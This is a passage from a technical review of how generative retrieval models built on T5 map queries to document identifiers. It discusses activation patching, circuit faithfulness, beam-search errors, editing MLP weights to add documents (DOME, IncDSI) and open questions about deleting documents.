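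Measuring losses only on correct queries also biases the results, because the relevant document starts at Rank 1 and a patch can only leave it there or lower it. Even a small random disturbance would lower it in a few queries where another document scores nearly as high. Losses of 2% to 5% may therefore be weak evidence about a component's role. Adding random vectors of the same length as the change each patch makes would show how much of the loss comes from disturbance alone.

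Patching could also help explain the failed retrievals that Reusch and Belinkov set aside. If replacing a component's output with its average moved the right document up to Rank 1, that component would have been adding misleading information. The test-set results for the reduced models include queries with failed retrievals, but only as part of the overall total.

### Faithfulness of the reduced model

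The reduced model is an example of what researchers call a circuit, a part of the network that they expect to reproduce a particular behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure how well a circuit C matches the full network N with a ratio called faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A generative retrieval model whose components all output constants would return the same ranking for every query, so its Hits@1 would be close to zero. With Hits@1 as m, the reduced NQ10k model therefore has a faithfulness of about 38.0 / 40.4 = 0.94, the same figure Reusch and Belinkov report.

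Mueller and colleagues prefer the difference between two logits to a count of correct answers, and they measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes instead of one. They calculate two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that perform well with few connections. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it also penalises circuits that do better than the full model. A circuit with f = 1.2 raises the performance ratio but adds an error of 0.2 to the distance, because it has left out something that lowers the full model's performance.

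Their results suggest that Reusch and Belinkov's method is too coarse to find the smallest accurate circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 must identify which of two people receives an object, randomly chosen circuits had a distance of 0.75 from the model. A fast approximation to patching reduced this to 0.38 when it selected whole components and 0.03 when it selected individual connections between them. The connection-based method's distance was 0.29 when it used averages as replacements instead of outputs from another input. This comparison somewhat favors outputs from other inputs, because the benchmark also uses them to evaluate circuits.

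Patching connections would suit the retrieval models well because the three-stage account is mostly about connections. Researchers could keep the path from cross-attention to the interaction MLPs and cut its direct path to the unembedding matrix. If cross-attention affects the ranking only through the MLPs, retrieval should still work. However, the number of queries that still succeed when the late MLPs are averaged suggests that many would fail without the direct path.

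Any such circuit should also be consistent across different samples of queries. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) repeatedly resampled their examples and looked for connections whose scores stayed consistent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests that dropping connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others may make a circuit behave more like the full model. The results were uneven, though. For Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions, the circuit's distance from the full model's behavior was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

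## Models whose document identifiers have several tokens

Unlike an atomic model, a model with multi-token identifiers must keep track of the tokens it has already generated. Self-attention, which atomic models can mostly do without, may help with this. Retrieval can also fail in a new way, because the search for the best sequence may miss the document the model scores highest.

### Two ways to build an identifier

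Hierarchical clustering and residual quantisation both turn a document's vector into a short sequence of codes. In an invented example of residual quantisation, the first level's codebook contains the vectors (8, 2) and (1, 7), and the second level's contains (−1, −1) and (1, 0.5).

| Document | Vector | First code | Remainder | Second code | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | (9, 3) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1, 2 |
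| Another fantasy series | (7, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1, 1 |
| A football final | (2, 7.5) | 2 | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 2, 2 |

The Harry Potter vector is closest to (8, 2), so its first code is 1. Subtracting (8, 2) leaves (1, 1), which is closest to the second entry of the second codebook. Subtracting that entry leaves (0, 0.5), which a third level could encode.

Hierarchical clustering might make the same first split, but it would then cluster each group separately, so a second code of 2 would have unrelated meanings among the fantasy books and the football articles. In residual quantisation, all groups share the second codebook, so a second code of 2 always stands for the same small shift, (1, 0.5). With both methods, the second code can't locate a document without the first.

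This coarse-to-fine order helped on one dataset but not on another. Randrianarivo and colleagues trained models on residual codes in their normal order, in reverse and in a fixed random order. On NQ320K, the normal order did worst, with the right document ranked first for 45.4% of queries, compared with 46.8% for the reverse order and 47.7% for the random order. On MS300K, the normal order did best, with 21.3% compared with 17.1% for the reverse order and 18.0% for the random order.

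### Generating one token at a time

If the identifier y consists of the tokens y₀ to y_T, the model computes its probability as a product:

p(y | q) = p(y₀ | q) × p(y₁ | q, y₀) × … × p(y_T | q, y₀, …, y_T₋₁)

Systems usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities and rank documents by the sum. As *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) points out, a dense retriever typically computes one similarity per document, whereas in generative retrieval each token can change the score of the whole identifier. Four tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give the identifier a probability of 0.81. If one token's probability drops to 0.2, the identifier's probability drops to 0.17.

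When predicting token 0, the decoder holds only the start token, as in an atomic model. When predicting token 1, it holds the start token and token 0, and each later step adds one more position. The prediction always comes from the last position, which starts from the embedding of the most recent token, so information about earlier tokens has to reach it through self-attention.

From layer 1 onwards, self-attention can also pass on what cross-attention gathered from the query at earlier positions. In layer 0 of T5's decoder, self-attention comes before the first cross-attention, so it can only carry information about identifier tokens.

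### Patching one layer at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of a multi-token decoder matter for each token. They used T5-large on Natural Questions, where their main experiments use document identifiers built by residual quantisation. While the model predicted token 0, 1, 2 or 3, they applied mean patching to one component in one layer at a time, replacing its output with its average over the training set. They always gave the model the correct earlier tokens and measured the probability of the correct next one, so errors in the search for the best sequence cannot affect the results.

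| Averaged component | Effect on token 0 | Effect on tokens 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | largest drop, in middle and final layers | largest drop, in middle and final layers |
| Cross-attention | moderate drop in middle layers | noticeable drop in early layers |
| Self-attention | little or none | noticeable drop in early layers |

The importance of the MLPs is consistent with the account of atomic models, in which late MLPs do most of the ranking. The self-attention result is partly a consequence of the method. When the model predicts token 0, self-attention in layer 0 receives the same start token for every query, so its output is constant and replacing that output with its average for that position changes nothing. From token 1 onwards, the input depends on the identifier, so averaging removes information.

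That information doesn't have to come from older tokens. When the model predicts token 1, the last position already contains token 0 and the only earlier position contains the start token, so there is no older identifier token for self-attention to read from. Averaging self-attention must therefore remove either query information from the start position or something that self-attention computes from token 0 itself. The experiment does not distinguish between the two.

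The MLP result differs from what Reusch and Belinkov found in atomic models, where patching any single layer had no visible effect. Extra positions cannot explain the difference, because single MLP layers matter even for token 0, when the decoder has only one position.

The choice of measure might explain the difference in results. If a patch shrinks the correct token's lead but leaves it in first place, Zhang and colleagues would record a drop in probability, while Reusch and Belinkov, who looked only at rank, would record no change. This explanation assumes that Zhang and colleagues measured probability. Their text says they did, but their figure caption calls the measure accuracy. Reusch and Belinkov also tested only queries that the model answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues mention no such selection, so their sample probably contains more queries where the correct token and its nearest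 competitor have similar scores.

The models could also have a real difference. In an atomic model, training can fit each document's row in the unembedding matrix to that document's queries. In a multi-token model, many documents share each code, so the code's row has to suit the queries for all of them, and the MLPs may have to contribute more to the prediction. Measuring the log probability of the correct token in both kinds of model, on correctly answered queries only, would show how much of the contrast remains.

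The location of the important layers also suggests that multi-token models may start to select the identifier earlier than atomic models do. Guided by these curves, Zhang and colleagues chose layers 14 to 18 for their editing method, DOME. Four of those five layers belong to the bridging stage of atomic models, where averaging all 11 MLPs at once lost only 6% to 18% of the correct queries.

### What self-attention carries

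In her lecture slides, Reusch describes an attempt to separate the two kinds of information. She first reports that multi-token models resemble atomic ones in that cross-attention brings in query information, and MLPs read it and write the identifier. Under the logit lens, however, self-attention also promotes identifier tokens.

She then swapped the self-attention output at the last position in two experiments. In her example, the query is "wizard books", the model has generated the tokens 1, 5 and 2, and the correct next token is 8.

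| Information exchanged | Source of the new self-attention output | Next token in the source run |
|---|---|---|
| Previous tokens | same query, but with the prefix 7, 3, 4 | 9 |
| Query | same prefix, but with the query "sci-fi books" | 7 |

The further Hits@1 falls after an exchange, the more the model relied on the exchanged information. Reusch concludes that self-attention moves both query information and information about the previous tokens. Models rely heavily on both for harder datasets with more complex identifiers, and less on both for smaller datasets with structured identifiers. Some models depend mainly on the previous tokens. No paper on these experiments seems to have appeared, so the findings are best treated as preliminary.

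The pattern is plausible. In a small, well-organised collection, few documents remain after the first tokens, so the last position's own cross-attention and the embedding of the latest token may be enough to choose among them. In a large collection, many documents may still share the prefix, and the model needs more detail.

However, the exchanges do not completely separate the two kinds of information. The query information that cross-attention collects at an earlier position can depend on the tokens generated so far, so a different prefix may also change that information. Hits@1 could also drop because an unfamiliar combination of inputs disturbed the model. The evidence would be more convincing if the model switched to the token from the source run (9 or 7 in the example).

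Reusch's comparison includes a Qwen model. Qwen models normally have only a decoder, with no cross-attention. In such a model, the query and the identifier form one sequence, and only self-attention can move query information to the last position. The model therefore has to rely on self-attention for query information, which makes this reliance hard to compare with T5's.

### Constrained beam search

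An unconstrained decoder could generate token sequences that belong to no document. One published model gives each of 8.8 million passages an identifier of eight tokens, each with 2,048 possible values, which allows about 3 × 10²⁶ sequences. Systems therefore store the valid identifiers in a trie, a tree in which every path from the root to a leaf spells one identifier, and let the decoder choose only tokens that continue a path in the trie. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2021 paper by De Cao and colleagues for this technique.

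Following every path would take too long in a large collection, so beam search keeps only the k best prefixes at each step. Suppose k is 2 and the collection has nine documents with two-token identifiers:

| First token | Probability | Probabilities of the complete identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.08, 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.175, 0.105, 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.25 | **0.225**, 0.025 |

The correct document, in bold, has the highest probability of the nine. But its first token ranks third, so beam search drops it after one step and ranks the document with probability 0.175 first. A beam of three would have found the correct document, as would an atomic model, which scores every document at once.

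The model's probabilities are sound in this example. A first token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all documents whose identifiers begin with it, and token 1 leads because it covers four mediocre candidates. To distinguish this kind of failure from one inside the model, researchers can feed the correct identifier to the decoder and calculate its score directly. If it scores higher than the identifier the search returned, the search caused the failure. If it doesn't, the model scores a wrong document higher, and a wider beam will not put the correct one first. Only the second kind of failure needs to be explained in terms of MLPs and attention.

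### How often the search is at fault

On NQ320K, the model seems to cause most of the failures, rather than beam search. Randrianarivo and colleagues found that the share of correct first results differed by less than one percentage point between a beam of 100 and greedy decoding, which keeps only the best prefix. Widening the beam to 500 did not change Hits@100, even though a beam that wide can keep nearly all of the 512 possible first tokens in their identifiers.

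The model's accuracy on single tokens supports the same conclusion. With residual codes, it predicted the first of 16 codes correctly for 70% of queries. It predicted the last code correctly for only 82%, even when given the 15 correct codes before it. Search matters more on MS300K, where beam search with product codes scored 2.9 points higher than greedy decoding.

The evidence for search errors is stronger on MS MARCO, the collection of 8.8 million passages. Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decoding*, reran a published system called Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval (PAG), which tries to keep promising prefixes in the beam. Besides its sequence of codes, each passage has an unordered set of 64 planning tokens. In one quick step, the model gives every planning token a weight for the query, and a passage's plan score is the sum of the weights of its tokens. The 1,000 passages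 with the highest plan scores then influence the beam search:

prefix score = score of its tokens so far + best plan score among the 1,000 passages that start with this prefix

A prefix gets no bonus if none of the 1,000 passages' identifiers start with it. In the nine-document example, the three possible first tokens have log probabilities of −0.92, −1.05 and −1.39. If the plan adds 1 to token 3 and 0.4 to each of the others, the scores become −0.52, −0.65 and −0.39, so token 3 is kept.

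Mekonnen and colleagues came within 0.002 of the published MRR@10 results. MRR@10 is the mean reciprocal rank, with anything below the tenth result counted as zero.

| Method on the MS MARCO development queries | MRR@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| With plan, beam of 100 | 0.386 | 0.671 |
| With plan, beam of 10 | 0.380 | 0.644 |
| Without plan, beam of 100 | 0.350 | 0.613 |
| Plan scores alone | 0.303 | 0.569 |

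With the plan, a beam of 10 does better than a beam of 100 without it, and sequential decoding takes about 46 milliseconds per query instead of 266. This gain would be expected if the beam often dropped relevant prefixes. But it may overstate the problem, because the formula also adds the plan score to complete identifiers, and some of the improvement could come from combining two different rankings. Running the model without a plan but with a much wider beam would isolate the effect of pruning.

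Mekonnen and colleagues also altered queries without changing their meaning. Reordering the words had little effect, but misspellings lowered MRR@10 from 0.362 to 0.215 in this test, and on average only 31 of the top 100 planned passages stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a typo splits a word into unusual tokens that no longer trigger the right planning tokens.

Most of the damage from misspelled queries seems to come from how the models represent the query, rather than from a bad plan misguiding the beam search. Giving the misspelled query the plan from its correctly spelled version raised MRR@10 by only 0.015, about a tenth of the loss. The correct plan alone would have scored 0.315, but the combination scored only about 0.23, so the sequential decoder must have handled the misspelled query badly enough to override a good plan. The dense retriever TAS-B, which uses no beam search,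 lost 44% of its score on misspelled queries, compared with 41% for PAG.

### Errors that a perfect model would make

In *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an ideal model that scores the relevance of every possible document exactly. They prove that beam search on this model can reliably find the best document and still miss many other relevant ones.

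The proof concerns the first token. Relevant documents are rare and have high scores, but each first token also covers a huge number of irrelevant documents with low scores. In the limit of a large vocabulary, a search that keeps as many first tokens as there are relevant documents will very probably keep no more than about half of the first tokens that lead to relevant documents.

Their simulation shows why. Each first token covers 2²⁵ documents, or about 34 million. A relevant document scores about 5,400, while an irrelevant one scores at most 2.7. But the irrelevant scores under one token add up to about 39 million, and this total has a standard deviation of around 3,800 across tokens (calculated from their set-up). A token with no relevant document can therefore easily outscore one that has a relevant document. In the simulation, about half of the relevant first tokens were kept, although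 the highest-scoring one always led to a relevant document.

Wu and colleagues found a milder version on MS MARCO, using another retrieval model's scores in place of true relevance. They treated the 50 highest-scoring passages as relevant and kept the best 50 of 256 first tokens. On the development queries, the kept tokens included 67.5% of those that led to a relevant passage, and the top token led to one for 90.5% of queries. On two smaller query sets, they included 53.7% and 63.3%. A typical beam of 100 would keep more. Wu and colleagues tested only one identifier scheme and caution that their results are sensitive to the assumed distribution of relevance.

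The theory fits the small effect of the beam on NQ320K, where researchers mostly check whether one labelled document ranks first. The theory also predicts that the beam does more harm in searches with many relevant documents.

Wu and colleagues also identify an error that comes from the trie. Suppose an ideal model for all possible documents gives tokens 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. The documents in the actual collection account for 10% of the probability under token 1 and 90% of the probability under token 2, so the correct probabilities for this collection are 0.1 and 0.9. But the trie only rules out tokens that have no valid continuation. Both tokens have one, so their probabilities stay at 0.5 each.

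They measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.37 in this example. If all documents are equally relevant and the collection is a random sample, they derive an approximate lower bound of

0.05 × number of codes per level / number of documents

For 256 codes and 8.8 million documents, this is only about 0.0000015. The error grows when relevance is concentrated on a few documents, because nearly all of a token's probability can come from one document that the collection lacks. In the simulations, the error reached about 6 in the most extreme case.

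A model trained on exactly the collection it searches avoids this error because it can learn the right probabilities. The error can arise once the collection changes, because updating the trie changes which identifiers are valid but doesn't change the model's probabilities.

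## Adding documents by editing weights

If a few decoder MLPs turn a query's meaning into a document identifier, changing those MLPs should be enough to add a document to a trained model. Zhang and colleagues built an editing method on this idea, so their results also test the three-stage account.

### Why trained models miss new documents

To simulate a growing collection, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 90% of the documents in Natural Questions. They gave the other 10% identifiers from the same clustering procedure but did not train the model on those documents.

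| | Recall@10 | Accuracy on first token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial documents | 0.862 | 0.774 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| New documents | 0.173 | 0.423 | 0.385 | 0.420 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned only an approximate mapping, because its accuracy is 42.3% on a single token but 17.3% on complete identifiers. The drop in single-token accuracy from about 0.77 to 0.41 is better evidence for this conclusion. The gap they cite arises mostly because all three tokens in an identifier must be correct. If the model got each token right independently, it would get all three right for 0.423 × 0.385 × 0.420 ≈ 7% of queries. Recall@10 can be higher because it allows ten attempts.

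The 7% is close to the Recall@1 of 0.071 that Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for this type of model on new documents. For initial documents, the same calculation gives 45%, but Recall@1 is 0.655. The model therefore seems to get an initial document's identifier either entirely right or entirely wrong, while its errors on new identifiers look almost independent of one another. The figures may come from separate runs, since Recall@10 on new documents is 0.193 in one table and 0.173 in the other.

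Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026), in *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, found the same failure with other identifiers. They trained T5-base, a smaller T5 model, on half of Natural Questions and tested it on the rest. Even when the search could return only documents from the new batch, Hits@10 averaged 9.0% with product codes and 20.3% with identifiers made from titles and web addresses. Titles probably help because the model learned their words in pretraining.

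Zhang and colleagues blame the decoder, because the encoder places new documents near related old ones. Their evidence, a two-dimensional plot of documents from three clusters, shows that the encoder captures a new document's general subject, but not whether it can distinguish two documents on the same subject. The encoder swaps on NQ10k are stronger evidence, because those encoders were never trained on the documents the decoder retrieved.

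### How DOME changes an MLP

Zhang and colleagues' method, DOME (docID-oriented model editing), treats an MLP as a memory that looks up values by key. The key k is the list of neuron activations, and the columns of the matrix W_out are the neurons' output vectors, so the MLP's output is W_out k.

DOME changes only W_out, about 21 million weights across five layers. A given state still activates the same neurons, but they contribute something different to the layer's output.

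For each new document, a separate model generates queries that the document would answer. DOME turns each query into one edit request per identifier token. For the identifier 3-1-4, the requests are to produce 3 after the start token, 1 after 3, and 4 after 3-1.

**Edit vectors.** For each request, DOME runs the model and records the MLP's output m at the last of the five layers. It then searches for a vector δ that makes the right token likely when added to m, keeping all weights fixed:

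δ = argmin −log p(right token | query, prefix, MLP output m + δ)

The desired value for this key is v = m + δ.

**The weight update.** DOME collects the keys and desired values of all requests in matrices K₁ and V₁. It also collects keys K₀ from queries about initial documents, for which the output should stay the same. The update Δ minimises two squared errors at once:

‖(W_out + Δ) K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖Δ K₀‖²

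The first term is small if the new requests get their desired values, and the second if the old queries get their usual ones. The solution is

Δ = (V₁ − W_out K₁) K₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Zhang and colleagues print the last two factors in the opposite order, in which the matrix dimensions generally do not match.

Suppose an MLP has two neurons and a single output. A new request activates both neurons, so its key is (1, 1), and its edit vector is an increase of 6. An old query activates only the first neuron, so its key is (1, 0). The formula gives Δ = (0, 6), which raises the output for the new request by 6 through the second neuron and leaves the output for the old query unchanged. If the old query's key were also (1, 1), any update would change both outputs by the same amount, and raising both by 3 would give the smallest total error.

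In practice, an update to W_out generally can't satisfy every request exactly. An MLP with 4,096 neurons has at most 4,096 linearly independent keys, while adding 1,000 documents with seven queries each and four tokens per identifier produces 28,000 requests.

**Spreading the update.** DOME divides the change over layers 14 to 18, starting with the earliest. Layer 14 makes a fifth of the required change, layer 15 a quarter, layer 16 a third, layer 17 half and layer 18 all of it. DOME reruns the model after each update, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the next.

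### Why edit vectors for the same token become alike

Editing methods for language models usually change facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, and the answers mostly differ from fact to fact. Document identifiers, however, use a small set of codes, so many unrelated queries have the same correct next token. Zhang and colleagues found that the edit vectors for these queries were nearly identical when they used only the correct token as the target. They argue that the model then can't learn from the update which token goes with which query.

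DOME therefore mixes two targets. The hard label puts all the probability on the correct token, and the soft label is the model's original prediction:

target = (1 − λ) × original prediction + λ × correct token

Over 50 optimisation steps, λ rises from 0.3 to 1. In this made-up example, the correct token for both queries is 4:

| | Token 4 | Token 7 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A, original prediction | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
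| Query A, target at λ = 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Query B, original prediction | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Query B, target at λ = 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Both queries, target at λ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The targets differ at first, so the searches for δ start in different directions. Since both searches end with the same hard label, any lasting difference must come from their paths. Zhang and colleagues found that the mixture did make the vectors less alike and raised Recall@1 on new documents from 0.646 to 0.686.

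Zhang and colleagues' other ablation, which removes the hard labels, has a puzzling Recall@1 of 0.325. Without hard labels, the target would be the model's original prediction, so the best edit vector would be zero and the weights would not change. They may have kept a small hard component, or their base model may do much better on new documents without editing than the model in their diagnosis.

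### Retrieval after editing

Zhang and colleagues compared DOME with fine-tuning methods and three editing methods on their model with residual codes. The fine-tuning methods train the whole model further, either on the new documents alone or, in DSI++, on queries for old and new documents together. The editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, edit facts in language models, so Zhang and colleagues adapted them to identifiers.

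| Method | Recall@1, new documents | Recall@1, initial documents afterwards | Seconds per new document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.693 | not listed separately | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on new documents | 0.660 | 0.544 | 3.42 |
| DSI++ | 0.674 | 0.674 | 3.54 |
| ROME | 0.201 | 0.285 | 20.23 |
| MEMIT | 0.609 | 0.654 | 12.62 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.616 | 0.647 | 12.12 |
| DOME | 0.686 | 0.692 | 2.14 |

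Recall@1 on the initial documents was 0.696 before any update, and DOME barely reduced it. On new documents, DOME came within 0.007 of full retraining. It also worked with two other identifier schemes, scoring 0.683 and 0.675. The number of generated queries mattered more than the identifier scheme, since Recall@1 fell to 0.506 with only one query per document. On MS MARCO, DOME had a Recall@10 of 0.764 on new documents, compared with 0.772 for retraining and 0.759 for DSI++.

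These results support one part of the three-stage account quite well. DOME leaves the encoder, the attention components and the neurons' input vectors unchanged. Queries about a new document must therefore already activate a fairly distinctive combination of neurons around layers 14 to 18, or no change to W_out could link those queries to the right identifier. The existing model evidently brings enough information about unfamiliar documents into the decoder, but its MLPs do not yet produce the right output in response.

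The results are weaker evidence of where the initial documents are stored, because an edit could use spare capacity in layers that previously contributed little to retrieval. Performance also depended heavily on the editing method, with Recall@1 ranging from 0.201 to 0.686 even though all the methods edited layers chosen by the same analysis.

### Which layers accept new documents

Besides layers 14 to 18, which they had chosen by patching, Zhang and colleagues tried editing two other groups of five layers.

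| Edited layers | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | Stage in atomic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | 0.659 | 0.857 | bridging |
| 14–18 | 0.686 | 0.880 | bridging, except layer 18 |
| 18–22 | 0.536 | 0.717 | interaction |

They take this to confirm that the mapping to identifiers is concentrated in the middle-to-late layers. But editing worked worst in the interaction stage, where Reusch and Belinkov located most of what atomic models learn about a collection. Layers 11 to 15 worked nearly as well as the best group, although atomic models depend much less on the MLPs there.

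The simplest explanation is that the models differ. Multi-token models may start choosing an identifier earlier, as the single-layer patching also suggested. Applying DOME to an atomic model, or patching whole stages in the model that Zhang and colleagues edited, would test this.

Both results could also be true of the same model. New identifiers consist of codes that the model already uses, so the late MLPs may already be able to convert a description of a document into codes. An edit in layers 14 to 18 could correct that description and leave the conversion to the later layers, but only one layer follows an edit in layer 22. The late MLPs would then contain much of the mapping even though an earlier layer is the better place to edit.

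Similar edit vectors may also be a bigger problem for late edits. Near the output, the most direct way to raise a token's score is to add a vector that points along the token's row in the unembedding matrix. That row is the same for every query, so the edit vectors should become more similar in later layers. Comparing their similarity across the three groups of layers would test this.

### Whether finding a fact predicts where to edit it

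Research on language models gives another reason to doubt that the best layers to edit are the ones that store the information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared both sets of layers for 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

The researchers located each fact with a method called causal tracing. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers and measure how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those outputs carry the fact.

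Hase and colleagues then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there (correlation −0.13).

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was the same with other editing methods. Across four methods and five kinds of edit, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by zeroing layers, which is closer to what Reusch and Belinkov did, led to the same conclusion.

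Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. An edit could therefore store a fact in many different layers, even if the model already stores it in only some of them. This would explain why adding new documents to layers 11 to 15 works almost as well as adding them to layers 14 to 18. ROME also succeeded except at GPT-J's last layer, which fits the idea that later layers need to process an edit.

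The comparison is limited because Hase and colleagues replaced or adjusted facts that the models had already learned, while DOME adds documents that the model has never linked to an identifier. They also studied two decoder-only models, not T5. Still, their results make it hard to say that the layer ablation confirms or refutes either account of where documents are stored. Three groups of layers are too few to show that patching predicts editing success. A better test would measure, for each new document, how much patching each layer harms retrieval of the closest old documents, then check whether the most sensitive layers are also the best ones to edit.

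### New output rows in an unchanged network

With atomic identifiers, researchers can add documents without editing any MLP. In *IncDSI*, Kishore, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained a model that consists of a pretrained BERT encoder and an output matrix with one row per document. It has no decoder. To add a document, they fitted one new row and kept everything else fixed.

Let q be the average vector that BERT produces for the new document's queries, zⱼ the average for old document j, and vⱼ that document's row. The new row v has to satisfy

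q · v > q · vⱼ for every old document j

zⱼ · v < zⱼ · vⱼ for every old document j

The method looks for a short vector v that, with some margin, makes the new document rank first for its own average query and keeps it from displacing any old document.

Suppose two old documents have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the average queries (1, 0) and (0, 1). The new document's average query is (1, 1), for which both old documents score 3. With the row (2, 2), the new document scores 4 for its own query and 2 for each old document's query, for which that old document still scores 3. If the new document's average query were exactly (1, 0), no row would work, because the new document would have to score both higher and lower than the first old document for the same query.

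Kishore and colleagues were able to satisfy all the conditions for every document they added. The unchanged encoder therefore already separated each new document's average query from those of almost 100,000 other documents, even though it had not been trained on the new ones. The next table compares the accuracy (Hits@1 on Natural Questions) of IncDSI with that of training for ten more epochs on old and new queries.

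| Documents added | New documents, IncDSI | New documents, further training | Old documents, IncDSI | Old documents, further training | Minutes, IncDSI | Minutes, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 0.03 | 268 |
| 1,000 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 0.27 | 274 |
| 10,000 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 2.73 | 297 |

The smaller tests are imprecise. The percentages for 1,000 new documents are consistent with a sample of only 71 queries, so the difference between 62.0 and 67.6 is four queries. With 10,000 new documents, IncDSI's score on them is fairly close to that of further training, but its score on old documents falls about three points more. The balance between old and new documents depends partly on the settings. In the tests with 1,000 new documents, favouring them raised their Hits@1 to 76.1 and lowered that of old documents to 65.4.

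In this model, everything specific to a new document fits into one row of 768 numbers. The rest of the network only has to turn queries into vectors that such rows can separate. The atomic T5-large models also have a row for each document, so the same could be true of them. Their interaction MLPs might have learned a general way to separate queries, with the unembedding matrix holding most of the information about individual documents.

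Reusch and Belinkov's experiments do not rule this out. Retrieval fails when they replace the late MLPs' outputs with those of the original T5, but it would fail whether those MLPs had learned individual documents or a general transformation. IncDSI does not rule it out either, because a network that needs only new rows to retrieve added documents may still have stored its original documents elsewhere during training.

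Researchers could test whether the MLPs need to store individual documents by training an atomic T5-large without 1,000 of its documents, freezing it, and fitting rows for the missing documents from generated queries. If the model then retrieved them as well as the documents it had trained on, such storage would be unnecessary. If it did clearly worse, the MLPs would probably contain something specific to each trained document. This test would be a fairer version of the reverse encoder swap because the new rows would be fitted to the frozen decoder's own final states.

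IncDSI cannot add documents in this way to a model with multi-token identifiers, because changing a code's row to suit one document would affect every other document that shares the code. That makes the MLPs a more natural place to edit.

### A separate memory after the decoder

Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke left the MLPs alone and attached an extra memory to the end of the decoder. The memory contains a large table of vectors, 55,696 of them for Natural Questions. At each step, the decoder's final state selects a small number of rows, and the memory combines them into a correction b. Each valid next token then gets

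new score = old score + b · (the token's row in the output matrix)

They trained the model and the memory together on half of the documents, then added the other half in five batches. For each batch, they fine-tuned the model on the new documents alone, then froze it and adjusted 10,000 rows of the memory that the new queries used often and earlier queries used rarely. They did not change the 10% of rows that earlier queries had used most.

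The first column of numbers shows forgetting on Natural Questions, measured as the average change in MRR@10 (in percentage points) on earlier batches from when the model learned them to the end of the experiment. The last column shows the average score on each batch right after the model learned it.

| Identifiers | Method | Change on earlier batches | MRR@10 on new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product codes | fine-tuning only | −36.0 | 41.3 |
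| Product codes | with memory tuning | −14.2 | 39.2 |
| Titles and web addresses | fine-tuning only | −25.9 | 55.6 |
| Titles and web addresses | with memory tuning | −9.2 | 52.9 |

Most of this forgetting must come from the weight updates rather than the larger set of valid identifiers. When Mekonnen and colleagues kept the initial model unchanged and doubled the number of identifiers it could return, Hits@10 on the original documents fell by less than one point on Natural Questions and by at most three on MS MARCO.

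The partial recovery suggests that fine-tuning damages the link between the decoder's final states and the identifiers more than it erases the old documents. A correction after the last layer could hardly restore information that those states no longer contained. It is unclear, however, why the second step would help with old documents, since it uses only queries about new ones. Its loss is zero whenever the correct token already leads by a small margin, so it adjusts the memory only for new queries that the model still gets wrong or nearly wrong. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen rows would show whether the choice of rows matters or almost any small adjustment has the same effect.

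### Deleting documents

No one seems to have published a test of deleting documents from a generative retrieval model. Kishore and colleagues left changes to existing documents for future work, and Mekonnen and colleagues left intentional forgetting. *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking* (2024) defines document removal for neural retrieval models in general. After removal, the model should no longer treat the document as relevant to any query, but should otherwise behave like a model retrained without that document. The method replaces the deleted document with a suitable alternative, because a gap in the results could draw attention to what is missing.

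Deleting a document's row or removing its identifier from the trie is enough to stop a generative model from returning it, but the other weights don't change and may still contain information about the document. In an atomic model, researchers could test this by deleting the row and fitting a new one from a few generated queries. If the model then found the document more reliably than one it had never trained on, the rest of the network must have kept some information about it.

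Deletion should be a better test of where documents are stored than addition, because it has to affect existing information, whereas a new document can be stored wherever there is room. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, and tracing was hardly more useful for choosing a layer for erasure. An edit can suppress a fact without removing it from where it is stored, so a convincing deletion test would also have to check whether the document is easy to restore.

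## Comparison with dense retrievers, cross-encoders and factual recall

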